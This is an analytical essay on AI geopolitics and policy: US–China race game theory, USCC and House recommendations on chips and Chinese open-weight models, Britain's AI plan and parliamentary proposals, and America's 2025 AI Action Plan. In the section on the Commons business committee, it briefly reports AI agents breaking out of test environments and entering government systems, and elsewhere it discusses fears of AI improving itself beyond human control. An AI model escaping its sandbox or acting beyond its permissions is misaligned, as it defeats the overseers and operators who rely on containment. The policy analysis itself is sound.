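Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. If the United States holds back, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections or other evidence of Chinese restraint could change the American decision.

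If the winner could reliably control its superintelligence, racing alone would be worth more, say 5 instead of 3. Racing would then yield 2 + 3*p*, which beats the 1 + 3*p* from not racing, whatever China does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting China more would not make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman may therefore disagree with a confident supporter of the race only about whether the value is 3 or 5, which depends largely on how hard each thinks AI is to control.

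A supporter of the commission could also avoid this problem by arguing that AGI would bring a large advantage but not a decisive one. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and losing control of AGI would be less catastrophic. Ball's comparison with electricity fits this view, since no modern army can do without electricity, yet nobody would have organised its development like that of the atomic bomb. But the less decisive AGI is, the harder it is to justify the commission's recommendation to pursue it with wartime urgency and give it the highest priority in the defence economy.

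Katzke and Futerman's remedy also depends on each government being able to tell whether the other is holding back, and nobody has yet tested an AI inspection system on this scale. An agreement that one side could secretly break would lower *p* and might push both back to racing.

### From AGI to data and chips

There is little sign that Congress took up the proposal, and the commission's priorities soon changed. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a plan to merge several offices that run export controls and sanctions into one agency, because China keeps evading these restrictions. According to Breaking Defense, the commission's call for a sweeping national initiative was now mainly about quantum technology. For AI in physical form, such as humanoid robots and unmanned vehicles, the commission wanted investigations of Chinese dumping, a leading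 U.S. role in setting international standards and wider export controls, according to *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

On 24 November 2025, that same month, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which it compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The shared comparison is weak evidence that the commission influenced the order. The mission aims to speed up scientific discovery, whereas the commission called for a race to AGI. Officials also had an obvious reason to make the comparison themselves, since the Energy Department inherited several of its laboratories from the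 Manhattan Project.

Kuiken's priorities also changed. In August 2026 he called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The occasion was USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief on how China has treated data as an economic resource since 2020. The commission argued that American AI companies had used up most of the data on the open internet, while China was collecting data from factories, vehicles and businesses that web crawlers can't reach. Such data could help China build better robots for commercial and military use.

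Kuiken led a delegation to China in late July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that his hosts had not arranged many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Chinese executives risk a good deal by talking frankly to a body that keeps recommending restrictions on them. As a result, the people in Washington who most need to know what Chinese laboratories intend have trouble learning it from them directly.

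#### The 2026 recommendations

The commission's annual report of 18 November 2026 has two chapters on technology. USCC titled one of them "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", on data, and the other "Silicon to Sovereignty", on China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, describes some of the 30 recommendations:

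- Independent security assessments and time-limited permits for AI models in certain sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and national security, along with clearer disclosure of where a model comes from. The commission's concern is the risk from Chinese open-weight models.
- A duty on exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale will not use up manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs.
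- An "American Data Initiative" to manage federal data, consent rules for companies that sell personal information, and a ban on sending sensitive data to people under the jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, even if the person concerned agrees.

Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention the AGI project, though it does not cover all 30. This omission, the change at the top of the 2025 list and Kuiken's remark about data suggest that the proposal is at least no longer central. The commission has not dropped the concept, as USCC researchers still used it in March 2026, but in a paper about open models and factory data.

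The 2026 recommendations address safety only narrowly. The independent assessment and the expiring permit are real limits, and they go well beyond anything in the 2024 proposal. But the commissioners justify them by the danger of foreign models leaking data or weakening networks. None of the recommendations that Radio Free Asia describes deals with loss of control, or with an American model that proves dangerous in testing. Hospitals and power companies could benefit from the same checks on models from any country.

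The chip recommendation is also narrow, because an exporter could truthfully certify that a sale leaves enough chips for American buyers even if the chips end up with the Chinese military. Other export rules would have to block such a sale. The commission reported that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. The commission still saw a significant American lead in computing power, which it attributed mainly to export controls, so its case for restricting chips has firmer evidence than its 2024 case for a race to AGI.

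### The House investigations of Chinese AI

Committees of the House of Representatives reached similar conclusions about chips and models. In April 2026, one of them published a report on chips that backed several pending bills (Whitford, 2026, *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race*, for the news service MLex). Some of the bills would limit Chinese access to American chips and computing power, and others would restrict chipmaking tools.

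On the same day, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) describes a broad Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications. His view undermines any justification for chip controls that depends on an imminent Chinese superintelligence, but it is not an argument against the controls themselves, which would also slow the broader effort.

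The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on the larger investigation, into Chinese models inside American companies, on 20 November, two days after the commission's report. In its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the Select Committee accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models.

The committees found that businesses across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to their low price, flexibility and performance close to that of the best American systems. They also argued that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting the abilities of American models, and that the Chinese government is spreading Chinese models so that other countries will depend on them.

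*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, gives figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. The committees warned that such data could greatly understate Chinese use, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines and leave no billing record. The figure could also overstate Chinese use, because OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and are probably more willing to try a cheap Chinese one than a company that buys directly from OpenAI.

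#### Is this another Huawei?

The committees' chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars.

The comparison works well for how dependence begins, since a business that saves money today has little reason to think about national security. It is less convincing on the cost of switching. Replacing a model usually means changing software, whereas a phone company has to send people up its towers. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, cut off from the internet. Switching would be harder for a company such as Anysphere, which built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It would have to repeat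 much of that work with another model.

Uren found the committees "a bit handwavy" about what could go wrong. They warned that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, and he replied that this is probably true of any AI system. Companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The committees' classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it.

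The finding about extraction can also be disputed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which appeared before the House investigation ended, accepts that distillation is a serious problem but argues that it can improve a model only to a limited extent. Chinese laboratories have also published research that American specialists recognise as original. If that is right, punishing distillation would slow these laboratories somewhat, but they could still compete.

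#### An American alternative

The committees put "Build the American Alternative" first among their groups of recommendations, ahead of finding out which models organisations run, sharing information about threats and punishing extraction. Uren thought an American open-weight industry was a great idea, because companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have something comparable at a similar price.

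It is also the recommendation most at odds with the Gladstone plan, whose reasons for considering a ban on releasing the weights of powerful models apply equally to models from Hangzhou and California. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but to reduce the danger of misuse, the government would also have to decide which models are too powerful for anyone to release.

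## Britain's growth plan and Parliament's calls for limits

Britain can't match American or Chinese spending on AI, so its government has aimed for a share of the industry and some influence over how the technology develops. Parliamentary committees have focused more on the dangers. By November 2026 two of them had asked for a new AI law.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Soon after Labour won the 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a national AI plan. Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The government endorsed all 50 recommendations and scheduled most of the immediate steps for the next 12 months, according to *Unpacking the UK's AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. Ministers had chosen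 both the subject and the author, so the endorsement is better evidence that they agreed with Clifford than that he had persuaded them.

Clifford's best-known target was for the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a pool of publicly funded computing for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound to buy eight times as much computation by then, so twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much as the original if the government bought it all at 2030 prices. But he also assumed that the need for compute would grow fourfold every year, or twentyfold in little more than two years. The government could therefore meet the target on time and public researchers could still fall further behind the companies.

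Clifford expected private companies to own most of the data centres in Britain. To attract them, he proposed "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning approval and easier access to electricity. He also wanted the government to open up public datasets, recruit elite researchers from abroad and test AI widely in public services. He did not give a total cost. His claim that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a study titled *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*. The title suggests that the study focuses on Google, which is a reason to treat the figure with some care.

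None of the 50 recommendations requires a human to make any particular decision. Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and to explain soon how it would regulate frontier models. But he considered Britain's light regulation an advantage over stricter countries. He suggested that if existing regulators proved too cautious, the government could create a central body with the power to license trials of AI products and override a sector's rules.

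### Sovereignty as a kind of competition

Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with "national champions" at the frontier. His last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in companies, help them find computing sites and data, and persuade founders to move to Britain. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and influence over how companies govern their AI. He compared this approach to the industrial policies of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s.

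Clifford's plan describes competition among several countries rather than against one enemy. In the foreword, Kyle warned that Britain risked falling behind both the United States, an ally, and China, a strategic rival. Clifford compared Britain's copyright rules with the EU's and its number of AI graduates with Germany's. He hoped Britain would become "one of the biggest winners", which allows for several. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, used the more conventional language of a race in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, writing that "this race is speeding up".

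Arguments for sovereignty stem from a fear of dependence. If all the important AI companies are abroad, foreigners decide what AI systems may do, what they cost and who can use them. Clifford argued that a stake in those companies would also give Britain influence over safety. This is plausible, because governments have little influence over companies they neither host nor fund. However, a government trying to attract a company also has a reason not to impose rules that might drive it elsewhere.

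It is also hard to tell when a country has sovereign AI. Clifford listed DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014. DeepMind's London laboratory provides jobs and expertise, but its owners in California can still decide what it builds. *This week's Tech-law round-up*, from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee has since opened an inquiry that will consider what "sovereign AI" should mean for Britain. The committee is taking written evidence until 15 January 2027, two years after ministers accepted a plan for a sovereign AI unit.

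The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 has a similar aim and far more money. The Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. It also wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The largest difference from Britain is that the EU already had a binding AI Act. The Commission promised to help companies comply with it, whereas Clifford presented Britain's lack of such a law as a selling point.

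### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

A month after the plan appeared, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

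Some of the institute's work changed. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, it gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the government said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* contrasted his claim with the wider meaning of "safety", which also covers misinformation and AI's effects on society.

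The AI Now Institute interpreted the UK AI Safety Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). It warned that frontier models have security weaknesses, so putting them into defence systems could make a country less safe. At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services, and said it wanted more such deals to raise productivity (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*). The UK institute would therefore be testing models from companies that ministers also wanted as partners.

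People who mainly feared losing control of AI had less reason to object to the renaming. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute evidently kept working on risks from the models, since it briefed the prime minister in late November 2026 on AI that might improve itself without human direction. The renaming was a greater loss for people concerned with discrimination, who could no longer expect the government's best technical team to study it.

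### The Lords on weapons and nuclear command

Parliament had begun asking for limits before Clifford wrote his plan. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control over them at every stage from design to use, and lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

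The demand for a ban on AI throughout nuclear command went further than the pledge the American commission proposed in 2021, which would still have let AI help with early warning. A full ban would also protect the information a leader relies on to decide. A prime minister who has ten minutes to judge an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control but may have no way to check the warning.

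The government replied in February 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, and it considered existing humanitarian law a sufficient basis for regulating them. It promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI.

The refusal to define the term weakens the promise about weapons. Without a definition, nobody outside the Ministry of Defence can tell whether a new drone is "fully" autonomous, and officials can move the boundary as the technology improves. The government had reason to be cautious, because definitions were also an obstacle in the international dispute over banning these weapons. But Britain could adopt a working definition for its own forces without other countries' agreement, and ministers could revise it.

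### The human rights committee's bill and regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of six MPs and six peers, began an inquiry into AI in July 2025 and held ten hearings. Witnesses told the committee that the government's "deregulatory" approach would not deal with harms that AI can spread very quickly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

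The committee agreed, and called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Rijo counts 20 recommendations in the report in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026). The committee's main complaint was that British law applies mostly when someone uses an AI system, so the companies that design it can pass the responsibility to their customers. For example, if a small housing association buys software that ranks applicants and the software disadvantages Black families, the association may be liable for discrimination even though it didn't build the model and can't inspect it.

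The proposed bill would place duties on everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the size of the risk. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could sell or use them, and the regulator could order unsafe systems off the market. The committee also wanted the law to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI, which depends on their voluntary cooperation.

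The committee was stricter on human oversight than most strategy reports. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. It wanted people to receive enough information to challenge an automated decision about them, which would provide a check that doesn't depend on the official in the loop.

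#### A ban on developing AGI

The committee's most radical proposal was to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that might escape effective human control. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists this among the uses of AI that the committee wanted to ban, with the details left to a public consultation. The committee's press release mentions bans on subliminal techniques and some profiling, but not this ban.

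Such a ban would conflict with Clifford's plan, because he wanted companies in Britain to develop frontier AI and DeepMind's stated goal is to build AGI. Parliament would also have to define AGI precisely enough for courts to apply the definition. A British ban would not stop the same work in California or Hangzhou, so on its own it would protect Britain very little. It would make more sense as Britain's part of an international agreement. Some backbenchers already want something similar, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that a member of Parliament has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support.

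#### The regulators' doubts

Some of the regulators who would have to enforce new rules were less enthusiastic. At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI in some form. At a hearing in February 2026, regulators asked for closer cooperation and more money, and warned that legal powers alone would not solve the problem, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

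Regulators have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, but their point about money is good. A new regulator would compete with them for the same few specialists. Even with more money, though, none of the existing regulators would have the power to block a dangerous system before release.

### A second committee, and the government's answer

On 18 November 2026 the Commons committee that oversees the business department published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party. The committee argued that growth depends on safety because people will not adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems had damaged that trust. It also thought testing other countries' AI could become an export industry.

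A House of Commons select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, with rules that apply while companies are still developing a system. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation would let AISI keep working closely with developers while the regulator penalises those that break the rules.

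Clifford and both committees were willing to give a central body new powers over AI, but for very different purposes.

| Proposal | What the central body could do |
|---|---|
| Clifford, January 2025 | License trials of AI products that override sector rules, and take on the liability |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, block a launch or order a withdrawal |
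| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit or suspend a service |

The government answered the human rights committee later in November. It did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or legal powers for AISI, and said only that it would keep the existing framework under review. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, had warned when its report was published in September that a "wait and see" approach in such a fast-moving industry means noticing growing risks too late, according to *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The reply also leaves Clifford's request for quick clarity on frontier regulation largely unmet, almost two years after the government accepted it.

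Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, sounded far more worried on 30 November. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans for a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He wants AI that people can monitor and interrupt, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. The latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, though the announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

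Burnham promised to pass a cyber security bill that would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. He named no bill to regulate AI models, and only asked AI companies to be transparent and work with AISI. A middle power has good reason to seek an international agreement, since most frontier training happens outside its jurisdiction. But Burnham will ask other governments to accept independent checks on developers while AISI has no legal right to examine a model.

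## America's AI Action Plan, 2025

In his first week back in office, President Trump issued an executive order, dated 23 January 2025, that gave officials 180 days to write an AI plan. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. CSET credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who also advised Trump on national security. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball as the main staff drafter. Eight months earlier, Ball had criticized in detail the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, and the plan proposes nothing like it.

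Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions, which the authors sorted into three "pillars":

- Innovation covers deregulation, open models, research, and wider use of AI in business and government.
- Infrastructure covers data centres, chip factories, the electricity grid and cyber security.
- International diplomacy and security covers exports of American AI, controls on chip sales, tests of frontier models and biosecurity.

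### What winning means

*America's AI Action Plan* states that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and compares this race to the space race. Its introduction appears in *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a preamble quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

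"America's AI Action Plan" says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Winning therefore means getting the most people to build on American technology, and AGI does not appear in any of the plan's three pillars. The plan calls slow adoption by large organisations the main bottleneck. This focus on adoption is similar to that of China's "AI Plus" policy, which came out a month later.

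The space race is a poor comparison for competition in AI. Lomasky (2025), in *America's AI Race*, accepts that being first has advantages but denies that the winner takes everything. Only one country could be first to land people on the Moon, whereas many can profit from AI at once. However, The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

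Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed to a practical problem with the word "dominance". The plan calls for allies to build on American technology, but foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Britain's search for "sovereign AI" shows how an ally may respond.

### Removing rules, and adding one

The text of the three pillars, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with regulation. The White House budget office would work with every agency to find rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI and revise or repeal them. Officials would also review all the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, opened under President Biden. In finished cases, they would try to change settlements and final orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

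The most disputed measure concerns state regulation of AI. Agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if its rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own duties. America's AI Action Plan also says Washington should not stop states from passing "prudent" laws, but it does not define the word. A legislator drafting a rule on AI in hiring therefore can't tell whether it would put the state's research grants at risk, and that uncertainty could be enough to stop the bill. Chilukuri thought the effect would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related" funding, and he expected the sums at stake to grow as the government used more AI.

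America's AI Action Plan also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Many organisations use the framework as a checklist, so removing risks from it gives them less reason to look for those risks.

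Federal purchasing is an exception to the deregulation. The government would sign contracts only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This condition is new and hard to apply. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that training data can give a model a political leaning that nobody chose, which is why the words "top-down" matter. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government can choose what it buys, but argued that it can't use that power to punish a developer for offering other customers a model whose output reflects different views.

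America's AI Action Plan proposed exempting data centres from environmental review, speeding up their permits and allowing them on federal land. It called for more geothermal and nuclear power but, as CSET observed, left out solar and wind. It also did not address immigration, although Google and many others had told the government that foreign talent was important to the American lead. A government that put the race above everything else would probably have wanted solar and wind power as well as foreign talent.

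### The safety measures and their funding

America's AI Action Plan contains more on safety than its title suggests. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and calls for research into how a model arrives at its output (interpretability), how to keep a system within set limits (control), and how to make systems reliable when someone feeds them misleading or hostile inputs (robustness).

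| Area | Main actions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; priority in the next national AI research plan; a hackathon to find weaknesses | Needs funding, but no sum given |
| Evaluations | Guidelines for agencies; meetings at least twice a year; government tests of frontier models | "Invest" in test sites through the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation; no sum given |
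| Biosecurity | Compulsory screening of DNA orders by federally funded institutions; data sharing between suppliers | No new money; existing research grants serve as leverage |
| Incident response | AI failures added to emergency standards and government playbooks; sharing of known vulnerabilities | None mentioned |

None of the three pillars contains a dollar figure, whereas the 2021 commission gave Congress a table of sums for each agency. The White House can redirect some existing money, but Congress sets the total, so an agency could follow the interpretability recommendation with a large programme or a token one. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS made the same point about the plan's support for basic research and said the level of funding was the thing to watch.

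#### Tests without a power to stop

The plan would assign most of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI would test the most powerful American models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for backdoors, censorship and Communist Party talking points.

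CAISI would run the American tests "in partnership with" the developers. The plan does not require companies to take part, and it sets no result that would delay a release. If CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer would decide what to do about it. The plan reserves no decisions for humans, and it calls for the armed forces to switch quickly and permanently to AI wherever it can automate a task.

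#### Where the plan does compel

Biosecurity is the exception. Researchers order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which check whether the sequence resembles a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is genuine. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that make these checks, and it calls for enforcement rather than voluntary promises. The requirement would cover much of American science, though privately funded laboratories could still use suppliers that don't make the checks.

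America's AI Action Plan relies on the threat of losing federal money here, as it does against state AI laws. The administration was evidently willing to impose rules when it took a danger seriously.

Several of the other measures were defended as ways to help the country compete. Better interpretability, for example, would let the armed forces use AI in more situations. On incident response, Janet Egan of CNAS warned that a large AI accident could end the country's lead, just as a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy. These are good reasons for safety work, but they favour work that makes AI easier to adopt and give an agency much less reason to study a danger whose discovery would mean using AI less.

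### Who welcomed the plan and who didn't

Technology companies and business groups praised the plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who liked the plan's clear mission and focus on the benefits of AI. Another copy of the release, archived by the American Presidency Project, quotes the chip designer Arm, which expected data centres to be built faster. The White House chose these quotations, so they don't show how many people disagreed.

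The wider selection in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) shows the same enthusiasm among trade associations such as TechNet and NetChoice. More than 10,000 people and organisations had answered the government's request for ideas. CSET suggests the enthusiasm arose because the plan includes many proposals from the most prominent respondents, including faster permits, support for open models and pressure on state regulation.

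Anthropic praised the testing provisions but wanted the government to go further. Brad Carson, who campaigns for AI safeguards as president of the advocacy group ARI, described the plan as "about increasing oversight of AI systems" without hard rules. He welcomed its work on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response, but worried about its treatment of state laws.

Civil rights, consumer and privacy groups were mostly hostile. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the president was acting beyond any law Congress had passed. EPIC called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech". Color of Change, a racial justice group, said it would speed up harms such as polluting data centres in Black neighbourhoods and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. More than 90 organisations backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

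#### Why the same text divided them

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI often think the most urgent problem is that nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, and few people in government are equipped to find out. They therefore value a well-staffed testing centre even if it can't give orders, because officials who discover something alarming can ask Congress for more power. The plan's chapter on AI control was also a pleasant surprise to them, because Trump had begun his term by rescinding Biden's AI order, and in February 2025 Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

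Groups concerned with work, rights and corporate power are dealing with harms they can already document, such as faulty software rejecting a woman's job application. A federal test of an AI model's knowledge of nerve agents would not help her. She needs a law that lets her find out what happened and challenge it. Unless Congress passes one, it will probably come from her state, so the plan's pressure on the states threatens her most likely remedy.

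In its chapter on workers, America's AI Action Plan says that AI will complement people's work and not replace it. But the plan also includes measures in case workers are replaced: a research hub to study job losses, and rapid retraining paid for from available discretionary funds. It gives employees no new say over how employers use AI, so a union would find little in it to use in bargaining.

Some critics also saw merit in the plan. The Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "missed opportunity" but liked its support for evaluations and open models. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thought it was "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science". That seems about right, and it explains why readers' verdicts depended so much on which chapters mattered to them.

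### Do rules cost the lead?

The case for deregulation rests on the claim that safety rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Several companies made versions of this claim when they answered the government's request for ideas, and Abiri quotes their submissions at length.

OpenAI warned that state rules could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and so weaken the economy and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage might force developers to move abroad. But it also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

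These submissions mix the complaint that safety rules slow developers down with the complaint that fifty states might write fifty different sets of rules. The second is easier to defend, because a company that files several versions of the same risk report spends more money without making its model any safer. A single federal law with strict duties would solve that problem, but OpenAI's proposal would have replaced the state rules with only voluntary cooperation.

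Abiri replies by attacking the three premises he finds behind the argument. Trading safety for speed makes sense only if all three are true, so refuting one is enough.

#### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri relies mainly on Stanford's AI Index in assessing the first premise, that a lead won through speed will last. The fall in the American advantage from nine to two per cent comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On the MMLU exam, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, and the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power.

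Abiri attributes the convergence to the spread of knowledge. Developers publish many of their models, researchers change jobs, and each level of ability soon becomes cheaper. The price of using a model of a given quality fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model to match one of OpenAI's for about $6 million, though he concedes its total development costs were probably much higher.

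The figures are less decisive than they look. When two models both approach full marks on an exam, the gap between their scores has to close, even if one model is much better at harder work. Votes on a website measure which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with how well a model finds software flaws or designs drugs. And if China takes six months to match each American model, but the Americans release a better one every six months, China remains behind.

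Abiri's argument therefore holds against anyone who expects a permanent lead, but a short lead could still be worth having. He accepts this, and says the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure. A few months' sole use of a model that finds software flaws could allow that, if defenders used the time to repair them. The value of the lead would then depend on an organised safety effort, which racing alone does not provide.

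#### Whether deregulation speeds innovation

The effect of regulation on a lead in AI can't be judged in general, because it depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows development. If an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese rival that never slows down, a law requiring a month of testing before each release reduces its lead in released models to five months. The lead stays at five months as long as the engineers start on the next model during testing. If the law instead makes all development 10% slower, the laboratory does 10.8 months' work in a year, so its lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and is gone in five years.

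Abiri says that good rules often speed innovation up. His evidence comes mostly from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator lets firms try new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". It cut the average time to authorisation by 40%.
- The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.
- A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation.
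- IBM reported that common standards for tracing data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%.

Each example supports a narrower point than he draws from it. A sandbox helps firms partly because it spares them the usual procedure. The drug figures compare a slow review with a faster one, and a company with no review would be faster still. IBM was describing standards within its own business. None of the examples measures the effect of a government requiring frontier developers to test their models.

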